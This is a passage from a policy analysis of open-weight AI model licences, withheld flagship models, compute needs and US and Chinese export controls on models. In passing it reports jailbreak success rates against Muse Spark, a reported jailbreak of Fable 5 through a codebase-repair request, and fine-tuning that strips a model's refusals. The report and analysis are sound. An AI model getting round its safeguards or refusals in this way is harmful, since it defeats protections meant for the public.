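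Google's terms go further and require deletion of all "Model Derivatives", which include any model trained on Gemma's output to make it perform like Gemma. A model trained from scratch, without Google's weights, could therefore have to be deleted if its developers had used Gemma to write enough of its training material.

### Conditions on derived models

The Llama naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's output. From Llama 3.1 onwards, a developer may use a Llama model's answers to train a different model, but must begin that model's name with "Llama" if it distributes the model. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences forbade such training. A government that trained a national model from random starting weights, but used Llama 3.1 to write practice questions for it, would still have to begin the model's name with "Llama" if it distributed the model. Singapore's SEA-LION project already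 names its Llama-based models this way.

Google has no naming rule, but anyone who distributes a model derived from an earlier version of Gemma must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own licence. A public institute that publishes such a model is therefore bound by a foreign company's list of forbidden uses and must impose it on domestic users.

Some of the forbidden uses are ordinary government work. Meta's policy bars using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, and its FAQ gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's power grid. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* lists tracking people without their consent and making automated decisions that affect people's rights in areas such as employment, healthcare and social welfare. The item on automated decisions appears under a heading about misleading content,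 so it may cover less than its wording suggests. A benefits agency would want legal advice before using an older Gemma model to decide claims.

Meta's policy also forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", and Google's forbids attempts to override safety filters. A team that deliberately trained away a Llama model's refusals would probably be in breach, but one that weakened them by accident while teaching the model Indonesian probably wouldn't, because Meta's rule covers only intentional acts.

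### Changing the use policy after download

Google states in its policy that it may update the list of forbidden uses "from time to time", and the Gemma terms make the policy part of the contract. Google could therefore reasonably argue that a new prohibition binds people who downloaded the weights years earlier.

Meta has a weaker case than Google for holding users to later versions of its policy. Its licence incorporates the policy found at a web address, and the policy states that the most recent copy is at that address. Meta could argue that users must therefore follow whatever it currently posts there. But it reserves no right to change the policy, and the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a similar argument in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007). The court held that new terms a telephone company had posted on its website did not bind an existing customer who had received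 no notice of them. Google does expressly reserve a right to make changes, but California law would still require it to use that power in good faith.

Google has changed the main Gemma terms once in adopters' favour. The first version, from February 2024, required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". Willison (2024) objected that a main benefit of running one's own model is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts. Under the clause, a ministry would have had to repeat its tests each time Google issued an update. Google removed the requirement in the next version of the terms, dated 1 April 2024.

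Meta also edits licence pages after release, though the known edits are trivial. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) on Meta's site now gives a different web address for documentation from the one in the licence file that came with the weights, although both carry the same release date. An adopter that wants to prove later what it agreed to should save a dated copy of the licence and the use policy with the weights.

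### Military use for selected allies

Meta's use policy for Llama bans military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024, Meta exempted American defence and national-security agencies and their contractors (Clegg, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, 2024). It did the same for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (NDTV, *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors*, 2024).

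In September 2025, Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union to its list of allies that can use Llama for national security (Kaplan (2025), *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). Meta does not appear to have announced any additions since, which leaves ten countries on the list. Indonesia, Chile and Saudi Arabia, which all have national models built on Llama, are not among them. Their defence ministries would have to write to Meta, which considers such requests case by case. American agencies don't need to negotiate individually, because the US General Services Administration made a government-wide arrangement for them (GSA (2025)).

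Meta's Llama 4 policy, issued after the first exemption, still forbids military use without mentioning any ally. The exempted governments rely on a permission that Meta announced separately and might be able to withdraw for future use. Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider adding countries "in consultation with the US government", so Washington has some influence over who may use the published weights for defence, without having to pass an export rule.

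The ban in this form is hard to justify as a safety measure, since the model is equally capable in Tokyo and Jakarta. Clegg and Kaplan both point to an international declaration on responsible military use of AI, which the United States and many of its allies have endorsed. Accepting these common rules cannot alone explain which countries Meta exempts, because more than 50 states have endorsed the declaration and most of them are not on Meta's list. The better explanation, which Clegg gives at greater length, is that American open models should become the world's standard before Chinese ones do, and that Meta wants to support the security of the United States and its closest allies.

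The list also seems to conflict with Meta's European exclusion. A German defence contractor may apparently use Llama for national security, but the exclusion bars it from using the multimodal Llama 4 models because its principal place of business is in the EU. Kaplan does not explain which rule prevails.

### Copyright and contract

All these conditions rest on the assumption that Meta and Google own licensable rights in the weights. It is uncertain whether copyright protects weights at all, and no court seems to have decided the question.

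American copyright covers original expression by a human author. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that labour and expense alone do not earn protection, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court confirmed that a machine can't be the author. Training sets a model's weights automatically, without an engineer choosing any of them. A court could still find enough creativity for protection in the engineers' choices of training data, network design and training settings, but those choices shape the weights only indirectly, and nobody could have predicted the result. European law separately protects investment in databases, but generally only for makers based in the EU.

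Meta's wording leaves room for this doubt because Meta licenses its "intellectual property or other rights" in the materials without specifying which rights exist. Google's terms don't use the word "copyright" and rely on the user agreeing to them.

A contract can bind someone even if copyright doesn't protect the file. Meta's licence takes effect when a user clicks "I Accept" or uses the model, and a user who then breaks its rules breaches the contract. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who copies the weights from another person without seeing the terms could argue that they never accepted them. Copyright would bind that person too, which is why doubt about whether it covers the weights matters so much to Meta.

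Doubt about whether the licence is binding helps a national programme less than an anonymous downloader. A public institute has usually accepted the licence through a named employee, and may have printed "Built with Llama" on its website, so it could hardly deny knowing the terms. Meta would still have trouble with a lawsuit. It gave the model away, so it would struggle to show financial loss and would probably seek an order for the institute to stop using the model. A government could plead state immunity, although American law makes exceptions for commercial activity. Meta would also need a court in the adopter's country to enforce an order from California.

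Whether copyright covers model weights hardly matters to an adopter of an Apache-licensed model, because the license already grants any copyright permission the adopter would need. But a government that releases its own national model under restrictive terms could face the same difficulty as Meta in enforcing them.

### What Meta and Google have enforced

In its Gemma terms, Google reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use of the model that it reasonably believes breaks the agreement. Google has no technical way to do this to a copy someone else holds, so the clause matters in practice mainly where Google or a cooperating company runs the model. Meta acknowledges in its FAQ that it can't see a model's inputs or outputs once someone has downloaded it. Meta would usually learn of a breach only if the user or a third party disclosed it.

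In the best-known breach of Llama's ban on military use, Chinese university researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, used a Llama 2 model to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions (GZERO Media). The breach became public because they wrote a paper about it, which Reuters reported on 1 November 2024, days before Meta opened Llama to American defence users. Meta called the use unauthorised, but no penalty for the researchers has come to light. The case shows that the ban can do little against a determined user outside the reach of American courts, though it is no guide to how many law-abiding institutions the ban deters.

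Meta has acted against distributors. It had shared the first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but someone leaked it. In March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a program that downloaded the leaked files, though copies continued to circulate. Neither Meta nor Google appears to have enforced a use policy in court against someone who downloaded Llama or Gemma.

Many developers seem to ignore licence terms when they build on other people's models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) examined the licences of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of the steps from a model to an application, developers replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the lineage of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to become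 more permissive as developers fine-tune one another's models, often in violation of the original terms. Both studies compare declared licences and don't show whether anyone used a model in a forbidden way. A programmer who puts a permissive licence on an application may also mean it to cover only the code. Even so, a ministry that takes its base model from another developer's repository can't rely on the licence listed there and needs to check the original model's terms.

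Large institutions behave differently because they have legal departments. The South Korean telecom operator SK Telecom publishes a *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, which advises developers to apply the licence's restrictions to derived models. Governments have similar reasons for caution. The OSAI Index, a European catalogue of AI models, records that the Llama 4 licence is not a recognised open-source licence, so a public tender that requires open-source terms would exclude Llama 4 regardless of its performance.

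Meta can also make a model harder to obtain without alleging any breach. In its FAQ, Meta recommends that users who can no longer find Llama 3.1 70B in the official download process use Llama 3.3 70B instead. An adopter that lost its only copy of the older model in a disk failure would have to find another host or repeat its tests on the newer version.

### Gemma 4 and the move to Apache

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 under Apache 2.0. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), it is the first Gemma family with that licence, which lets developers build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". In the launch post, Google said it made the change in response to users' feedback and promoted the licence to "sovereign organizations" as a foundation for digital sovereignty. In August 2026, Meta released a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model under the same licence (licence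 listed in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*).

The change doesn't apply to older models. The day before the launch, Google revised the old Gemma terms to state that Gemma 4 has its own licence, but left them in force for earlier versions. The launch post names Bulgaria's BgGPT as a successful adaptation of Gemma. Versions of BgGPT built on earlier Gemma models remain subject to the use policy and the duty to delete, and their developers would have to repeat their post-training on Gemma 4 to be free of these conditions. Hosts don't always separate the two sets of terms. For one Gemma variant, NVIDIA lists Apache 2.0 alongside the old terms and the old use policy.

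The new licence is clearly better for an adopter worried about dependence, because Google can no longer end the right to use a downloaded copy of Gemma 4 over a forbidden use, or add new prohibitions. But the new licence also drops the ban on overriding safety filters. A government that trains Gemma 4 to answer requests it was built to refuse may break its own country's laws, but it doesn't break Google's licence. Neither company is known to have enforced such a ban against an adopter, so dropping it probably removes little protection in practice. The loss would mainly be at cautious institutions that obeyed the old terms voluntarily.

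## Meta and Alibaba: holding back the newest models

A permissive licence helps an adopter only if the developer publishes the weights. More national projects are built on Meta's Llama models than on any other family. Meta and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, both kept their best models closed for part of 2026. Each has since published a strong model again, but with conditions on commercial use.

| Date | Developer | Model | Weights |
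|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Withheld |
| Spring 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus | Withheld |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | Withheld |
| May 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | Withheld |
| July 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Withheld |
| 10 August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer | Published under Apache 2.0 |
| 2026, after Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Published without vision, under a custom licence |
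| 12 October 2026 | Meta | Muse Wonder | Withheld |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | Published under a custom licence |

### Muse Spark and the biological-risk finding

Meta launched Muse Spark inside its own assistant, a year after publishing the weights of Llama 4. Fortune (2026) considered the new model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, and reported that Meta hoped to open later versions.

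Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, sets out the safety case for keeping the model closed. Without safeguards, the model reached the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats. Meta could not rule out that public access would materially contribute to the attacks described in its risk framework. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

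Some of those safeguards work only on a hosted model. Meta trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor suspicious users over time. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the monitoring. The refusals also had gaps. In a general test of prohibited requests, automated attackers that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

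Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later gave Bloomberg the same explanation. He said the model had triggered "high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology, according to TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

Meta's own results complicate this explanation. The company compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of bottlenecks, the difficult steps on the way to a chemical or biological attack. The best open model scored lower than Muse Spark on the chemical tests (53.3 to 66.7), higher on the biological tests (56.3 to 50.0), and the same on carrying out an operation (92.0). An open model about as capable in this respect was therefore already available, so publishing Muse Spark would have added less danger than the "high risk" label suggests. However, the other two open models scored far lower,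 and publishing Muse Spark would still have given attackers a second capable model.

Meta also had a product to protect. In July it began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 at $1.25 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *Why Meta is selling AI models now* (Heath, 2026) reports that Wang regarded these sales as a real business, not a learning exercise. In its safety evaluation of the same version before safeguards were applied, Meta (2026) could no longer rule out "high risk" capabilities in cybersecurity either.

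### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Muse Glimmer, Meta's first open release of the Muse family, is a small model with 30 billion parameters. Meta made it by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for coding, document analysis and other private work on local machines. It mostly scores higher than Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.6 27B on Meta's benchmarks, but slightly lower on an independent index that Raschka cites in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*. A programme that had waited sixteen months for a successor to Llama 4 could already have had a comparable small model from Alibaba.

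Muse Spark Open, which followed in October, is much larger, with 816 billion parameters. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of the model that Meta had kept closed in April. Three days before publishing it, Meta had launched a better model, which it offers through its own servers (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

*Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Wang on Meta's current policy: "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", for reasons of both safety and capabilities. Wang also said that Meta would keep releasing good open models and that the world's open models should be American. An adopter that stays with Meta can therefore expect open weights, but probably not those of Meta's most powerful models.

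The new licence is also less generous than Glimmer's. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free, which implies that others must pay or ask permission. A state-backed company that plans to sell services should read those terms before it starts training.

### Qwen's closed flagships and the Qwen3.8 licence

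Alibaba was keeping its "Max" models closed well before 2026. It offered Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September only as hosted services. In spring 2026, it began withholding the weights of other models in the range, including Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles speech and video, and Qwen3.6-Plus. It continued to release smaller models with weights. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models and that developers have made over 300,000 others from them, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

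Alibaba is reportedly holding back its newest models to make money. It runs a large cloud business, and customers who can get the best Qwen model only from Alibaba have to pay it for every use. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* describes a plan to take a share of large users' revenue, similar to Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3, under which partners share revenue once they pass a threshold. Forkast reports that such deals take up to 30 percent of revenue and that Alibaba had not yet set its own rate.

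Alibaba then published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its top model, under a licence with three thresholds. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the licence to the MIT licence with these conditions added:

| Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|
| A product with more than 100 million monthly active users | The product must credit the model |
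| A product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue | The product must credit the model |
| A business that sells access to models, or an AI work assistant, with more than $50 million in revenue over 12 months | The business must get a separate licence from Alibaba |

None of this affects a ministry that runs the model for its own staff, because it sells nothing. The third threshold could affect a national champion such as Indosat, the Indonesian telecom company that helped develop Sahabat-AI and takes in more than $3 billion a year. If Indosat rebuilt Sahabat-AI on Qwen3.8-Max and sold access to it, the outcome would depend on which revenue counts. According to eWeek, the threshold applies to the aggregate revenue of the business, so Indosat might exceed it on the first day if its phone contracts are included. DeepLearning.AI reports that it applies to the revenue of the service built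 on the model, which would keep Indosat below it for years. A company in this position needs Alibaba to confirm in writing which revenue counts before it trains anything.

Crossing that line may also affect more than the competing service. Qwen's terms for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, require a company that sells model access to get the separate licence before it uses the software or anything derived from it "for any commercial purpose". If the Max licence has the same wording, Indosat would also need permission for a customer-service chatbot built on the same weights.

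This is a form of hold-up that the Apache licence prevents. A company that has spent two years building on Qwen3.8-Max and then passes the $50 million threshold has to negotiate with Alibaba over a copy it already holds, and Alibaba can set its price knowing what it would cost the company to switch to another base model. Forkast reads the threshold as a way to tax or control rival hosts. That seems right, since a host has to seek a licence once it earns about $4 million a month, while the maker of an ordinary application can earn five times as much before it even has to display the model's name. But rival hosts would also protect a small state from Alibaba's cloud prices by giving it another supplier.

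The published weights also handle only text and lack the hosted version's million-token context window, so users can't give the model as much material at once. A ministry that wants it to read scanned forms would need a second model for the images or have to send the forms to Alibaba.

### Which states can run 2.4 trillion parameters

Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only about 95 billion of them for each token. This reduces computation but does little to reduce memory use, because any parameter may be needed for the next token and the machine has to keep all of them ready.

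At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights take up 2.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB per server

Three servers can therefore hold the model with some room for users' text. Such servers have sold for roughly $350,000 each, so the minimum cost is about $1 million, plus power, cooling and people who can keep the system running. A whole civil service would need several times as many servers. Nearly every government could afford this, if it can get the chips.

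Changing the model is harder. Conventional training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the machine stores the weights along with the corrections to them and running averages of past corrections:

2.4 trillion × 16 bytes = 38.4 TB, or at least 273 H200 chips

Training on 100 billion tokens of new text takes 5.7 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. A cluster of 512 such chips, running at a realistic fifth of its rated speed, would finish in less than a week. Few countries have hundreds of these chips in one public cluster, though Britain and Japan have thousands. The University of Tarapacá in Chile, a partner in Latam-GPT, planned a cluster of 96. Those 96 chips would be plenty to run Qwen3.8-Max and enough to train a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed, but they are about a third of what full training needs.

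A smaller state could forgo full training, or rent a foreign cluster for a week and bring the finished weights home. It could also choose a smaller model. Muse Spark Open fits on one H200 server at one byte per parameter. Meta also demonstrated it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, though that setup would suit a small office better than a ministry. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released under an unmodified Apache license, can run on a laptop when compressed. The countries with the least computing power will mostly use models of about that size, so whether developers keep publishing small models matters more to them than whether a flagship model is closed.

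### Safety and revenue as motives

Meta gives safety as a reason for withholding weights, while Alibaba's reported reasons are commercial. These motives are hard for outsiders to tell apart, because either would lead a company to sell its best model as a hosted service and publish an older one later.

Muse Spark 1.1 had possible "high risk" capabilities in two areas before safeguards, yet Meta published the weights of the next version in October, within about three months. Meta gave that version extra safety training and said that it met the thresholds for release, with a full evaluation to follow. The training may be unusually hard to remove, or Meta may have decided that comparable Chinese models had made its own caution pointless. But the release came three days after a better product went on sale, which fits a commercial motive at least as well. Constantin points out that Mark Zuckerberg,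 Meta's chief executive, had also said five weeks earlier that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them.

Still, safety was probably a real concern. If Meta had only wanted an excuse, it would have had little reason to publish test results in which an open model did about as well as its own. But Wang has also called selling access to Meta's models a real business, so the company probably had a commercial motive too.

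Constantin also suggests a regulatory motive, since the EU's AI Act spares free and open models some paperwork. This can't explain much, because the exemption requires a genuinely free licence, which Muse Spark Open may not have, and doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk.

Alibaba's motive is more clearly commercial. The published weights lack vision and long context, which customers pay for, and a revenue threshold would not stop a terrorist with little money. Constantin also reports that Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin in October that open source was Europe's only route to independence. That is a fair argument for using open weights, but Alibaba had recently kept several of its best models closed.

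An adopter's remedies depend on whether a developer withholds a model for commercial or safety reasons. Alibaba's commercial limits are negotiable, and a government could buy a licence or a private copy of the full model. A developer that believes its weights could help someone make a pathogen shouldn't sell them at any price, though it might offer a trusted government a supervised installation. Safety-based closures are also more likely to happen together. If one model becomes dangerous at a certain level of biological skill, its competitors will too when they reach that level, so several developers could stop publishing weights within months of each other.

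### How fast a held copy falls behind

Two of Epoch AI's estimates give a rough schedule for the ageing of a copy: the average open-weight lag of 8 points in the first five months of 2026, and the closed frontier's rise of 14 points a year. An adopter that downloads the best open model and then keeps it for *t* years should therefore expect a gap of about

8 + 14*t* points

Closed models may have improved faster recently. Epoch AI estimated that the same 8-point lag was equivalent to four months, which implies that closed models were gaining about 2 points a month, or 24 a year.

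| Age of the held copy | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 24 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| New | 8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 15 | 20 |
| 1 year | 22 | 32 |
| 2 years | 36 | 56 |

The slower rate is safer for planning because it covers a longer period, and new models arrive in jumps that can distort a figure from five months. It also fits the one case that can be checked directly. The gap between Qwen3-235B and the best closed model widened by about 15 points in eleven months, or 16 a year. At 14 points a year, a programme that replaces its base model annually will be 15 points behind on average, and one that replaces it every two years will be 22 behind.

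A delayed release harms adopters much less than a permanent stop. If Meta released the weights of every model six months after it began selling it, an adopter that used only Meta's models would be about 7 points behind Meta's paying customers at each upgrade, and the gap wouldn't grow. If Meta stopped releasing weights, the gap would reach 14 points after one year and 28 after two. By this measure, Meta's new policy is a moderate loss for adopters, but far better than the complete closure that seemed possible in April.

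### Whether competition makes a withdrawal harmless

Many other developers publish weights, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and Google in the United States. If one stops, an adopter can move to another.

The events of 2026 support this reply quite strongly. When Alibaba withheld Qwen3.7-Max in May, adopters could already download Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored only 2.6 points lower on Epoch AI's scale. That gap equals about two months of ordinary progress, and the margins of error are large enough that the true gap could be zero. Epoch AI also found that open models trailed the frontier by an average of only four months, during a period when Alibaba withheld its flagship throughout and Meta withheld its own for part of the time.

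The reply is weaker for adopters that need a flagship model or won't use Chinese ones. Google's largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, too few to replace a flagship. A government that rules out Chinese models has fewer options, and Meta claims only that Muse Spark Open ranks first among American models.

Competition has done less to keep terms generous. Alibaba borrowed its revenue-sharing plan from Moonshot, the company adopters would have turned to when Qwen closed. Developers that need to fund ever larger training runs have similar reasons to charge, and they may see a competitor's new fee more as a precedent than as a chance to win its users. Alibaba, Google and Meta still offer smaller models under Apache terms, so the pressure to charge mainly affects the largest models.

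The bigger weakness is that the suppliers could all stop for the same reason. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of five developers has a 20 percent chance of ceasing to publish in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five stop is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now add a 5 percent chance of some common cause, such as a government order or a frightening biological result, that stops all of them at once:

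0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0503

The total is about 5 percent, nearly all of it from the common cause. Doubling the number of suppliers to ten would leave it at about 5 percent. An adopter gains much more from adding one supplier that isn't exposed to the common cause than from adding five that are.

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and all four are under Chinese jurisdiction. Treating them as four separate suppliers protects an adopter against a change of strategy at any one company, but not against a Chinese rule on publishing weights. To guard against such a rule, the adopter needs a fallback model from another country, tested in advance, even if it scores somewhat lower.

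## Washington and Beijing: export controls on hosted models and on weights

A government can cut off several suppliers with one order, and in 2026 both Washington and Beijing moved to restrict exports of finished AI models. In June the United States barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models that were available only through hosted access. In October China proposed requiring licenses to export its most powerful models. The proposal exempted hosted access and focused on transfers of the technology itself, including weights.

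### The June order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an export control directive, issued on national-security grounds, that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

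The directive's reach inside the United States follows ordinary American export law, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. Applying the law to hosted access was more of a departure, because Commerce Department guidance since 2009 had generally treated remote use of a provider's computers as a service outside the export rules. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

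Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying with the directive. According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic didn't explain why it needed to go further, but a company that identifies customers by email address and payment card usually can't tell which of them are US citizens. Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If providers build such controls, the next order will be easier to issue, because the government could cut off foreign ministries without angering American customers.

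The letter gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic inferred it from what officials said. It understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak (a way past the model's safeguards) that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

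This account comes from a company with a lot of revenue at stake, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. For a foreign customer, the lack of such a process matters more than who was right about the jailbreak. A ministry using Fable 5 had no warning of the order and no published criteria from which to predict it.

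The Commerce Department withdrew the order within weeks. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026), a weekly bulletin on trade measures from the city of Shenzhen, listed the department's ban on foreign use of the two models in its 22 June issue and the revocation in its 6 July issue. The ban therefore lasted at most 24 days.

A ministry that had built its assistant on Fable 5 could have moved to an older Claude model or to another American company's hosted service, after repeating its tests. But Washington could send the same letter to OpenAI or Google. If the ministry wanted a model that no American order could switch off, it could have used Kimi K2.6, which scores 11.5 points below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's scale, or about ten months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. The ministry would have needed suitable servers already, since buying and installing them would probably have taken longer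 than the suspension lasted.

### American rules on published weights

Washington has had much less control over weights once a developer publishes them. American export rules have long left out technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction. A company may need a licence to send an unpublished design to one foreign customer, but it generally doesn't need one to post the same design on an open website.

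The Commerce Department kept this distinction in its first control on model weights, the "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted all models with published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one, because controlling those would have achieved little. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Its AI Action Plan that July encouraged American companies to release open-weight models so that other countries would build on American technology, which is much the same reason Meta gives.

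The Commerce Department can narrow the exemption for published technology. In 2020 it excluded files that tell a machine how to produce a gun, so a person who posts such files online may need a licence even though they are free to everyone. The department could similarly exclude weights above some level of capability. A developer might challenge that rule as a restriction on speech, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The argument is weaker for weights, because programmers write code partly to communicate with one another, whereas no one chose the individual numbers in a model.

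The reasoning behind the June order would be hard to limit to hosted models. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. Open-weight models would fail such a test more easily than hosted ones, because their safeguards are easier to remove. If Washington applied the June standard to weights, it would have to act before they were published. Afterwards, it could press American sites such as Hugging Face to remove the files, but it couldn't recover a copy of Llama or Gemma from a server in Jakarta.

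### What China's draft covers

China's commerce and science ministries published their proposal on 16 October as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to the national catalogue of export-controlled technologies, banning Chinese companies from exporting 14 of them and requiring a licence to export the other 26 (full text in Xinhua, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, under the headings of large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern solar power and biomedicine.

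The thresholds for large models became widely known through Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, reports that a model meets the catalogue's criteria if any one of these is true:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ operations;
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters;
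- its capability is in the global top ten.

The computing threshold is the same number that the Americans used in 2025, but it would catch few of today's large Chinese models, because most of them use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, uses about 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, it would reach the threshold only after training on

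10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3.8-Max was trained on the same amount, it would have used roughly a fifth of the computation allowed under the first threshold, not counting later reinforcement learning. It still exceeds the second threshold, which limits the total number of parameters, including those idle at any given moment.

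A developer could avoid the second threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which needn't be noticeably worse. The top-ten criterion would still catch that model if it was good enough, but this criterion is the hardest to apply. Stan's account specifies neither a ranking nor a rule for counting several versions from one company. If each version counts separately, American companies could fill most of the ten places. If each company gets one place, several Chinese developers would probably qualify. A model can also drop out of the top ten within months, and it could then leave China without a licence if it met neither of the other thresholds.

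The draft would also ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Chinese law uses these labels for information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public welfare. These rules probably wouldn't cover a chatbot trained on public web pages, but they might cover a medical model trained on a province's hospital records.

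Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on how it supplies the model. The spokesperson for China's commerce ministry explained the distinctions in an interview published by ifeng, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The table compares them with the American order.

| How a foreign user gets the model | US order of June 2026, for two Anthropic models | Chinese draft, for restricted models |
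|---|---|---|
| Hosted access through an API, app or website | Barred for foreign nationals | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not offered | Outside the controls |
| Weights published for everyone | Not offered | Automatic licence |
| Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Not applicable | Automatic licence possible |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Not offered | Licence required |
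| Technology already public | Not applicable | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson said the test in all these cases is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Hosted access is exempt because the weights stay with the company. Hosted access also lets Beijing cut off the user later, as Washington did in June. The exemption thus benefits foreign customers in the short run, but it favours the form of supply that makes them most dependent.

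Under China's existing rules on technology exports, the authorities have 30 working days to decide on an application for an ordinary licence, and the exporter may not begin substantive negotiations with its customer until they approve it. After the two sides sign a contract, the authorities have another 15 working days to issue the licence. But the spokesperson promised that in cases that qualify for automatic licensing, companies could basically export as soon as they had reported.

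When a developer withholds its best model for commercial reasons, a government can try to buy a private copy. Under the draft, a ministry that wanted to buy the complete Qwen3.8-Max, including the vision capability that Alibaba left out of the published weights, would need permission from Beijing as well as from Alibaba. If Alibaba published the same weights for the whole world, an automatic licence would be enough.

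It is odd to treat one identified ministry more strictly than the general public. The spokesperson justified the controls partly on safety grounds, saying that criminals or hostile groups could use technology to generate malicious code against critical infrastructure. But automatic licences for publication would not stop these groups from downloading the weights. Officials may intend to refuse licences for a truly dangerous model, in which case the licences aren't automatic. Or the draft may rely mainly on its separate bans on particular tools to prevent misuse, and treat general models chiefly as valuable technology that competitors might want.

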